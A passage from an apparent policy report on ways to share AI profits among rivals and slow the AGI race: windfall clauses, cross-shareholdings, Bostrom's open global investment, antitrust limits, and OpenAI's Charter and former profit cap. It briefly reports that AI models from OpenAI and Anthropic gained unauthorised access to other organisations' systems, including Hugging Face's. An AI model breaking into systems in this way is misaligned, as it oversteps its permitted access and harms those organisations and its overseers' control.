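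So the claim that signing is cheap still holds for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but it is now weaker for the leading labs, whose signatures would matter most. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this, writing that "the clock is ticking" and that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign. They also limited the legal argument, saying that signing would not by itself breach directors' duties unless windfall profits were imminent. They suggested that a firm with better odds might commit to smaller payments. That would keep the cost of signing reasonable, but the firms most likely to have a windfall would then share the least of it.

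### Avoiding payment

A firm might try to avoid the clause by booking its profits in a subsidiary or a parent company that never signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose having the parent sign and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. They argue that a firm could not lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because corporate law lets it pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, and a binding clause creates a debt.

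Selling the AI to a company not bound by the clause would not help shareholders avoid it either. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the shareholders would keep $1 trillion of that after the clause. The sale price counts as profit, so the shareholders would lose money by selling for less than $3 trillion, and at that price the distributor would get at least as much as it would have without a sale. This argument would not apply if the leading researchers resigned and founded a new company, because there would be no sale price to count as profit.

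Profits are also easier to hold down than market value, since managers can spend money before it becomes profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payments on market value, which a firm cannot lower without angering its shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

A firm with profits of 2% of today's world output would save $251 billion for each year it escaped the clause, so it would have a strong incentive to look for gaps in the wording. Its opponents would have drafted the text years earlier with a tiny fraction of that money. Spending more on lawyers brings diminishing returns, which limits the firm's advantage. To reduce it further, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and that the distributor own part of the firm and have access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. They concede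 that a company of this size might bribe or threaten officials, and that the clause depends on the rule of law, which it cannot guarantee.

### Would investors go elsewhere?

An investor choosing between two equally promising labs would prefer the one that had not promised away part of its profits. If only the more conscientious labs signed, investment would shift to the others, and a conscientious lab would be less likely to win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem proves unavoidable. They propose paying the distributor in non-voting shares and selling new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This would protect new investors by putting the whole cost on the existing owners, and it might require a change to the company's charter.

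They are less worried that the clause would discourage innovation in general, since it applies only to profits that investors think very unlikely. Anyone hoping to slow a race would welcome some discouragement, provided that all the leading labs signed.

Taxes add to the problem for investors. The clause counts profit before tax, and American companies can normally deduct donations only up to 10% of taxable income. If a government taxed windfalls at more than 50%, a firm could therefore owe more than a dollar on each extra dollar of profit in the top band. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a suitable global tax should replace the clause. Counting profit after tax would also solve the problem.

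### Who decides how to spend it?

That suggestion about tax comes from Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Larks mainly argues that, in practice, the winning firm's managers would decide which causes count as benefiting humanity. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally gets 10% of the profits. If the clause took half the profits, the same person would keep 5% and direct another 50% to charity. Larks thinks that for a billionaire with strong political interests, controlling a charitable fund is nearly as good as owning the money. The clause would then make winning more attractive, and a rival who dislikes the winner's politics would have more reason to race.

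The 50% figure overstates the effect because it applies only to profits above 10% of world output. If profits were 2% of world output, the same chief executive would keep about 9% of them and direct another 10.5%, which is still almost twice as much influence as without the clause.

One commenter replied that all three distributors in the 2020 report are independent of the firm. Larks answered that the criticism concerned attempts to put the clause into practice, and that a firm's managers would have great discretion over the makeup of any trust they set up. Larks thought board oversight would help little because many technology companies have boards full of the founder's friends. The fund that Anthropic announced in 2026, which it wholly owns, is the kind of arrangement Larks had in mind. The proposed solution is for every lab to name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as all people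 equally, so that no chief executive can advance a favored cause by winning. But O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of distributor open, and they list giving firms some influence over the spending as a way to win them over.

### From private pledges to public claims

In the same exchange, Larks knew of no firm that had both signed a windfall clause or something similar and set up a legally binding trust. Leading developers have since made other kinds of promises. Anthropic's pledge of shares comes closest, since the amount can grow with the company's value, but it has no profit threshold and the board has discretion over the increases. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns as a precedent, but that cap limited payouts to shareholders.

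The Windfall Trust is an organisation that grew out of one part of the 2020 report. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* says it would hold clause payments on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest first, raising the income floor over time. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes its aim as a global safety net against unemployment caused by AI. The organisation now also studies what governments could do. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, a guide to policy responses, reports that few policymakers are developing specific plans.

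Much of the recent work looks to the state instead of to voluntary contracts. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) argues for establishing public claims on AI profits early, before contracts and business structures become hard to change. The claims might be royalties on scarce computing power, public stakes in infrastructure or a social wealth fund. A windfall clause, by contrast, requires no large payment until a firm earns 1% of world output. The paper leaves open how investors would respond to public claims, which is also the unresolved problem with the clause.

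American politicians have also taken up ownership. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* covers Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI equity tax and President Trump's interest in voluntary government stakes. Either would share the gains among Americans, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread them across the world. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Anthropic has proposed payments resembling a basic income, along with new taxes, but only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Because these measures depend on job losses, a company could earn a windfall without triggering them. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* announced research by the think tank ECIPE comparing employee ownership, citizen investment and social wealth funds.

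### A weak brake on racing

Larks describes slowing the race as one of the clause's main purposes. O'Keefe and colleagues do not list it among their policy reasons for the clause, which are to address lost jobs, inequality and a turbulent transition, and to set a good example. Some later work on races nevertheless treats the clause as a payment between competitors.

In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two firms decide when to deploy a very advanced AI that might prove catastrophic. When the winner takes nearly everything, the model has a "suicide region" where each firm deploys early for fear that the other will. If the two share the gains equally, that region disappears, and each firm deploys only when the expected gains justify the risk. The paper suggests a windfall clause as a way to achieve this, because it would guarantee a payoff to the firm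 that comes second.

The clause in the 2020 report guarantees the second firm nothing, because the money goes to a distributor. It is a gift to outsiders, and in the earlier example such gifts did little to restrain the two equal labs.

At these rates, redirecting the money to the loser would not be enough to make restraint worthwhile. In that example, with a 20% added chance of disaster, the winner had to hand over 29% of the prize. The illustrative schedule reaches 29% of profits only when a firm's profits equal about 15% of world output. At 2% of world output, the loser would get barely a third of what was needed.

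A clause written to slow a race would therefore need higher rates, a lower threshold, and the other signatories as beneficiaries. Larks expects that giving the windfall to investors in all the leading AI firms would reduce the incentive to race, but would probably break antitrust law.

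## Would it help if rivals owned shares in each other?

If rivals own shares in each other, each holds its stake in the winner before the race ends, and that stake gains value as the winner does. A windfall clause instead creates a debt that falls due once the winner is rich, and somebody then has to measure the windfall and collect the payment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists windfall allocation between companies as one option for making a race less winner-takes-all, and exchanging shares would be a simple way to do it.

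A rival that owns shares in the winner still depends on the winner for cash. The winner's directors decide whether to pay dividends. If they keep the profits in the company, a shareholder who wants money has to sell shares to someone who expects a payout later.

### What an exchange of shares would be worth

Suppose the two equal labs in the earlier example each own 30% of the other. If one wins the prize of 100 and pays it out to its shareholders, the losing lab receives 30. When racing added a 20% chance of disaster, restraint became the better choice once the loser got about 29, so a 30% stake is just large enough.

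But the winner also owns 30% of the loser. If the loser pays out the 30 it receives, 9 goes back to the winner, which passes 2.7 of that to the loser, and so on. The winner's outside shareholders end up with 77 and the loser's with 23. A board that acts for its outside shareholders would still do better by racing. Each lab would have to own about 41% of the other to bring the loser's outside shareholders up to 29.

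By the same reasoning, if each of Gan's three labs owned 20% of each of the other two, outside shareholders would hold the remaining 60% of every lab, and the effect would be the same as pooling half the prize. In the earlier extension of his model, that lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

A share swap would be less useful between companies of unequal value. If the leader is worth three times as much as the laggard, a 30% stake in the laggard is worth only as much as a 10% stake in the leader. An even swap would therefore give the laggard less insurance than the leader, even though the laggard needs it more.

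### How a winner could shrink the claim

A 30% holding is a share of whatever the company owns at the end, and the company's managers can change that in several ways. The table shows what the loser would receive directly from a prize of 100.

| What the winning company does | What the loser receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Doubles the number of its shares and sells the new ones to others | 15 |
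| Moves its AI into a new subsidiary and sells 60% of it to others | 12 |
| Issues a separate class of shares with a right to the first 50 of any payout | 15 |

If the winner did all three, the loser would receive nothing. The parent company would get 40 from the subsidiary, and the new class of shares would take all of it.

Any of these steps can be legitimate. AI companies constantly sell new shares to pay for chips, and a sale at a fair price leaves the old shareholders with a smaller part of a richer company. They lose out when insiders know that the prize is close and sell shares cheaply to themselves or their allies. The parties could protect each shareholder with a right to buy new shares in proportion to its stake and a veto over moving the AI elsewhere. Without such terms, a minority shareholder would have to sue the directors or the controlling shareholder. In 2025 Delaware changed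 its corporate law, making controlling shareholders' deals harder to challenge.

### Bostrom's open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a wider version of shared ownership. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, under government regulation and with shareholders from all over the world. Individuals, charities and state investment funds could buy shares. So could governments that the host country regards as strategic rivals, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country.

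Bostrom proposes shares mainly because property law already exists and investors already trust it, whereas a new international body would take years to build. To guard against seizure, he suggests that the host government, most likely the United States, pledge not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell, and ideally write these pledges into laws and treaties. The company could also place data centres and intellectual property in several countries.

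He also suggests a technical safeguard in which several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. The threshold could be set so that no single country could shut the company down, but two thirds of them together could if the host country violated their contractual rights.

Wide ownership might calm rivals for two reasons. A foreign government that owns part of the leading company gains when the company succeeds, and it gets votes on how the company develops the technology. Wealthy and powerful people in each country would also have their own money at stake, giving them a reason to oppose confiscation and sabotage. Bostrom compares this with an American state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He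 estimates that share ownership, though extremely unequal, is slightly less unequal than dividing everything equally among Americans would be.

Bostrom claims only a modest effect on racing. He says such a stake is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might reduce their urgency or scale. He can imagine it being decisive if everyone came to see racing as extremely likely to end in disaster. In a later version of the paper, he describes the model as "basically the status quo", since many of the companies involved already sell shares, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. The present race is therefore some evidence that shared ownership doesn't have a strong calming effect, though the existing version lacks the protections he proposes and gives China little access.

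### Seizure, and shares without a say

Foreign investors have good reason to doubt that a government would leave their shares alone. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. A government would be even more tempted to interfere with foreign shares in an AI company central to its national security.

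Bostrom expects AI companies to be more exposed to seizure than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves partly by spreading jobs across political districts. An AI company would employ few people, and voters might blame it for unemployment. Domestic investors face the same danger from a windfall tax or nationalization. Bostrom's remedies make seizure politically harder, but they would do little against anyone with a decisive advantage, who could take shares as easily as break a promise.

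Shares may also give their holders little or no control. Bostrom describes three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and everyone in the world can buy only the first. If a company issued 900 million, 90 million and 10 million shares of these classes respectively, the first class would receive 90% of the profits and cast under 8% of the votes. A rival holding those shares could still collect a payment, which is all the two-lab example requires, but it could not block a new share issue that diluted its claim or win a vote for slower training.

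A rival state may care more about its lack of a say than about the money. Bostrom accepts that China might build its own AI even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted them to pay, because depending on another country's technology would leave it militarily exposed. If AI creates enough wealth, a tiny stake would satisfy any ordinary material want, but many people and governments care about their position relative to others, and no payment can give all of them the position they want.

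### The holdings that exist

Several AI companies already have competitors, suppliers or both among their shareholders. The figures below come mostly from company announcements, and later share sales may have diluted the older stakes.

| Holder | Company | Size of the holding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion invested | November 2024 |
| Google | Anthropic | 14%, without votes | March 2025 |
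| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, valued at $135 billion | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | AMD, a chip maker | Right to acquire up to 160 million shares, about 10% | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion committed | November 2025 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion committed | November 2025 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | Early 2026 |
| Nvidia | Meta | $3 billion | October 2026 |

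Google's figure comes from court filings that the New York Times reported. Nvidia first signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s web of AI bets* reports the Meta purchase and also reports Nvidia's stakes in the French developer Mistral and in xAI, now part of SpaceX.

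Nvidia's holdings have grown quickly. Nvidia (2026) valued its securities with no public market at $43.4 billion on 26 April, up from $22.3 billion three months earlier. By the autumn, its stakes in private companies had reached $65.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Nvidia also reported that its holdings of listed shares rose from $12.9 billion in January to $42.8 billion on 26 July.

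These shareholdings have not visibly slowed any company. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly doubled in a year, from $57 billion to $115.8 billion, so its customers were buying more computing power while it was buying their shares. The race might have gone even faster without the holdings, but nobody can observe that.

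Most of these stakes also go only one way, which makes them poorly suited to restraining a race. Google loses something when it takes business from Anthropic, but its 14% stake is a weak deterrent, and Anthropic has no matching stake in Google. Restraint by one lab achieves little in Gan's model of three labs. If one lab cut its research to the level that would be best if all three adopted it, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed down.

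Nvidia has stakes in several competitors, so it gains whichever of them wins. But its revenue in one quarter exceeds the value of all its private stakes, and that revenue grows when labs race. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said Nvidia should help finance its suppliers "so they can move as quickly as possible". The Straits Times notes that Nvidia's investments give AI labs more time to succeed. That could raise the risk by keeping a struggling lab in the race, since Gan finds a 53% probability of catastrophe when only two labs race, instead of 75%.

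### Do shared owners soften competition?

Investment funds also own shares in many competing companies, which economists call common ownership. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies, according to figures Bostrom cites. An investor with equal stakes in both labs of the earlier example would receive the same amount whichever won, so it would want neither to race, because the labs are together worth 100 if both are careful and 80 if one races. Economists disagree about whether managers act on what such investors want.

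The dispute began with *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), a study of American air routes from 2001 to 2014. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu measured concentration on each route by combining the airlines' market shares with the overlap among their large shareholders. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors, which increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to fares, and found higher fares on the routes it affected more.

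Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) rejected this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. An index that includes market shares can rise and fall with fares even if the owners have no influence, because fares and market shares affect each other. When they separated the index into its parts, they found that its link to fares came from market shares, not ownership. The results also depended on who the researchers assumed controlled an airline during bankruptcy. In *Common Ownership and Competition in Product Markets*, Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2021) found no robust relationship between common ownership and either prices or profits across many industries.

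Common ownership could weaken competition even if fund managers never contact executives. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that companies whose shareholders also owned shares in competitors tied executives' pay less closely to performance. Managers with less to gain from better performance may compete less hard.

Evidence on research is more relevant to AI than evidence on fares. In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, the same four economists argue that shared owners discourage research that mainly takes customers from a rival and encourage research whose discoveries the rival can also use. They find that common ownership is associated with less innovation among companies that sell similar products, and with more among companies that use similar technology. AI labs do both, so common ownership could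 speed up their research as easily as slow it.

The airline studies are also a poor guide to a deliberate exchange between labs. A fund manager with 5% of each company has a small, indirect influence, whereas a lab that owned 30% of its only rival would lose money whenever that rival did. Economists mostly agree that large direct holdings between competitors weaken their incentive to compete, so a share exchange big enough to slow a race could also raise prices.

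### Why antitrust law stands in the way

American law treats that weakened incentive as a harm. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying another company's shares when the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". It covers partial stakes, and it applies to competition in research as well as prices. The law exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but labs that swapped stakes in order to race less could hardly claim this. Section 8 limits when one person can serve on the boards of two competitors.

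Antitrust regulators sometimes let a company hold a passive stake in a rival. In 1990 the Justice Department challenged Gillette's purchase of a 22.9% non-voting stake in the owner of its razor rival Wilkinson Sword, then let Gillette keep it on the condition that it stay out of the rival's business. American agencies cleared Nvidia's $5 billion purchase of shares in Intel, another chip maker, in December 2025. Non-voting stakes are therefore easier to defend than voting ones, but they give the holder no vote on how fast its rival develops AI.

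Doubt about the law may deter cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on how far companies may coordinate on safety. He proposes clearer rules and legal protection for cooperation such as joint testing, sharing accident reports and an agreed pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. Gan points out that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already has courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against their harms.

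Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. Cross-holdings make the two hard to separate, because a company that owns 30% of a rival gains from the rival's high prices as well as from its caution. A contract that shared only very large profits would be easier to defend, though it would still need an exemption if it was meant to make the parties compete less.

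In the single-company version of Bostrom's proposal, the American government could waive antitrust enforcement so that the company could buy its competitors. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests a narrower form of joint ownership, in which AI developers would own an insurance company together, police one another through it and set minimum safety standards. The insurer would address the danger labs impose on each other by making them share the cost of one another's accidents. It would not address the race itself, because the winner would still keep the prize.

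### Public stakes

Public ownership avoids the problem of competitors owning each other, but it helps only the people whose government or fund holds the shares. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, without a board seat. A law passed that July gives American children born from 2025 to 2028 a $1,000 account invested in shares. Both give Americans a small claim on the success of American companies, as would OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the government. None of these would help people in either the US or China if a lab from the other country won.

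State investment funds come closer to insuring a country that has no leading lab. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority were among the investors Anthropic named when it raised $13 billion in September 2025. Both countries can share in Anthropic's gains without winning the race or asking the winner for help. But if a different company won, the Anthropic shares might be worth little, so a cautious fund would need shares in every serious contender.

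Rivals in the United States and China would find it hardest to own shares in each other. American reviewers of foreign investment can block a Chinese purchase of a significant stake or remove the stake's voting rights. Since January 2025, American rules have also prohibited many American investments in Chinese AI developers or required investors to report them, with an exception for publicly traded shares.

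## What became of OpenAI's promises to stand aside and to cap its profits?

Most plans for sharing AI gains between rivals are still proposals, but OpenAI made two promises while it was small. In 2018 it promised to stop competing if a suitable rival came close to building AGI first. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. The 2018 promise is still on the company's website, although OpenAI has said little about how it would keep it. The cap on investors' returns ended in October 2025.

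### The promise to stand aside

OpenAI's promise to stand aside is in its Charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

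A laggard that reliably gave up near the finish would make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts corners because a laggard might overtake it. A leader that knew the laggard would stand aside could choose complete safety, however much the two disliked each other. Gan's model supports the same conclusion, since catastrophe is less likely with two labs racing than with three. The benefit would be smaller if the third lab left only near the end, after it had taken many of the risks.

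The clause gives OpenAI nothing in return for giving up, so it isn't insurance. It makes sense only for a company that cares more about how AGI turns out than about who builds it. OpenAI described itself that way in its Charter, which says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

The words "value-aligned" also limit the promise to rivals whose victory OpenAI would not much mind. OpenAI has low "enmity" towards such rivals, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, so it would have little reason to race recklessly against them even without the promise. The promise does not cover the rival OpenAI fears most, against which a race would be most dangerous.

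The promise to stand aside could even encourage a friendly rival to hurry. A lab that expected to get OpenAI's researchers and chips as soon as it had an even chance of success would gain by reaching that point sooner. The condition that the rival be safety-conscious discourages such haste, if OpenAI applies it strictly.

### What the clause leaves open

The Charter names nobody to decide whether a rival is value-aligned, so the decision falls to OpenAI's own directors. They could almost always find a reason to say no, since any two labs disagree about something, such as military contracts or how freely to release models. The directors also have divided duties. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company a year after its restructuring, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit company's board.

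Judging how close a rival has come is harder still. Experts could argue for years about whether an existing system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Charter's example requires outsiders to forecast whether a competitor will build such a system, when that competitor may exaggerate its progress to investors or hide it from rivals.

"Before we do" is ambiguous too. Suppose OpenAI believes it has a 70% chance of building AGI within two years and a friendly rival has a 60% chance. The rival passes the test in the example, but OpenAI could still reply that it is ahead and has no obligation to stand aside. If the phrase instead refers to whichever lab first reached an even chance, somebody would have to work out when each lab's private estimate passed 50%. The clause therefore gives no clear answer in a close race, when labs have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

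Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over chips and staff. OpenAI (2019) went further when it first took in outside investors, and said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors". A merger today would need the nonprofit's written approval, and OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general in advance. Antitrust regulators would review a combination of two leading labs, and the rival would have to agree to it. "Stop competing" is also vague, because OpenAI could halt its most advanced training runs and still sell ChatGPT against the rival's products.

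Rivals cannot sue over the Charter because none of them signed it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a better claim, because OpenAI agreed terms with both before its restructuring. The Delaware terms, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), commit the company to using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is weaker on this point, since OpenAI agreed there to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" the company will use. OpenAI also agreed to let the Superior Court in San Francisco settle disputes. A judge could easily order OpenAI to keep the Charter published, but could order it to stand aside only after deciding that a particular rival was value-aligned and close to AGI.

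Another term might help OpenAI keep its promise to stand aside. When directors of the for-profit company decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Leaving a dangerous race looks like a safety matter. If it is one, the directors could not refuse to stand aside on the ground that it would cost investors money. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring.

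A rival deciding how much to spend on safety would want to know whether OpenAI will actually stop, but the Charter shows only that OpenAI has kept the option open. The Charter's "Technical leadership" principle also says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, and directors who wanted to keep racing could cite that principle.

OpenAI could make the clause more informative without giving up much, for instance by appointing outsiders to judge whether it has been triggered or by publishing a draft agreement on assistance. It accepted an outside judge in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, which requires an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI.

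### Have events met the trigger?

OpenAI's own forecasts arguably already satisfy part of the test. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would be running something in-house that deserved to be called AGI. If he is right, any lab less than two years behind OpenAI probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But Altman may be using a looser definition than the Charter's, and he has reason to sound optimistic because OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. His forecast also implies that OpenAI will build AGI first, so it could say that no rival is coming close "before we do".

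Some critics think OpenAI should already stand aside. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay whose author contends that Anthropic's safety culture and training methods make it the kind of project the Charter describes, so OpenAI should surrender the race to it. As summarised, the case concerns Anthropic's values more than how close it is to AGI. OpenAI could also dispute those values. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

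Not For Private Gain calls the promise a feature that distinguishes OpenAI from an ordinary AI company, and does not accuse OpenAI of breaking it. It asks OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still holds to the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

OpenAI has not declared that any rival meets the conditions for it to stand aside, and its recent statements point away from doing so. Altman (2026) doesn't repeat the promise in *Our principles*. The closest he comes is saying he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which would be cooperation among labs that all keep operating.

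OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, so Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on the website in September 2026, with the promise to step aside intact. But OpenAI now has two statements of principle, only one of which, the Charter, contains that promise, and it has not explained which prevails. This silence is awkward because Altman promises in the newer statement to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

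OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. In 2018 it saw rivalry late in the development of AGI as the danger. In April 2026 Altman wrote on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people "do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology widely so that "no one" has the ring. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

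There is a serious argument against the Charter clause. A lab that stops competing and hands its resources to the leader makes the race safer, but it also makes the leader more likely to gain a decisive advantage, and the public would have to trust that leader. Staying in the race keeps a check on the leader but makes the race more hasty. Which danger is greater depends on how likely a disaster is and how the winner would behave. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of that because it makes money by competing.

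OpenAI held back at times in 2026. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it adopted new safeguards and slowed some of its training. The dangers of its own systems prompted that restraint, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This episode is evidence that OpenAI can slow down under pressure, but it gives little indication of whether the company would yield to a rival.

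### How the profit cap worked

To raise money, OpenAI created a company in March 2019, OpenAI LP, that could take investment while the nonprofit remained in charge. Under this arrangement, which OpenAI called "capped-profit", investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, says Altman stated in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested in 2019, was not part of the first round.

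TechCrunch illustrated the first-round cap with an investment of $10 million, which would reach the limit after returning $1 billion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this investment also carried a right to 0.3% of everything OpenAI ever paid out. The investor would then receive these amounts:

| Total OpenAI pays out | With no cap | With a cap of 100 times | With a cap that has risen 20% a year for ten years |
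|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $500 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $15 billion | $1 billion | $6.2 billion |

The nonprofit would receive the difference between the uncapped amount and the capped one. With a fixed cap, it would collect $14 billion from this one investment if OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, and nothing if OpenAI paid out $100 billion. The last column reflects a change that The Economist reported in 2023, under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years. An investment that reaches the cap and then grows more slowly than 20% a year falls back below it, and one that never grows faster than the cap may never reach it.

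Altman presented the cap as both a safety measure and a way of sharing gains. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that the company had a cap so that it would have no incentive "to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

Suppose OpenAI can launch a powerful system now, with an even chance of paying out $5 trillion and an even chance of a disaster that leaves nothing. Or it can wait, make the system safe and pay out $2 trillion for certain. Without a cap, launching now is worth $7.5 billion on average to the investor in the table, and waiting is worth $6 billion. With a fixed cap of $1 billion, launching is worth $0.5 billion and waiting $1 billion. The investor would then rather wait, because the safe payout already reaches the cap and a larger one would add nothing.

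The cap does much less to discourage racing against a rival, because investors still have to win to reach it. Like a gift to the public in the example of two equal labs, it lowers the value of winning and gives the loser nothing, so racing stays just as attractive in proportion.

Profits above the cap also went to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. If Larks is right that managers value control over a charitable fund almost as much as wealth, the cap restrained the company's investors more than its leaders.

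### From capped returns to ordinary shares

OpenAI never presented the details of the cap as permanent. In the 2019 announcement it wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and it described itself as committed "legally and personally" to the mission. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stakes.

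As OpenAI's need for capital grew, investors gained influence over its structure. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said it could cut a planned $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed in December 2024 becoming an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. According to Not For Private Gain in November 2025, that plan would have made the nonprofit a separate charity without an explicit role in AI safety, and the promise to stand aside would not have carried over by default.

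A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI changed its restructuring plan so that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still abandoned the cap on profits.

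The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares, which rise in value with the company and have no cap on their gains.

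The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It can collect shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more shares the further the price has risen. Like a windfall clause, the warrant matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable. OpenAI has called the additional stake "significant" without giving its size. Because the Foundation collects at the end of the 15 years, it could receive the shares long after a race had ended.

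Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing as chair of OpenAI's board, argued that the new structure gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose that all the capped claims of investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and that the nonprofit received everything after that:

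| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's 26%, before any warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

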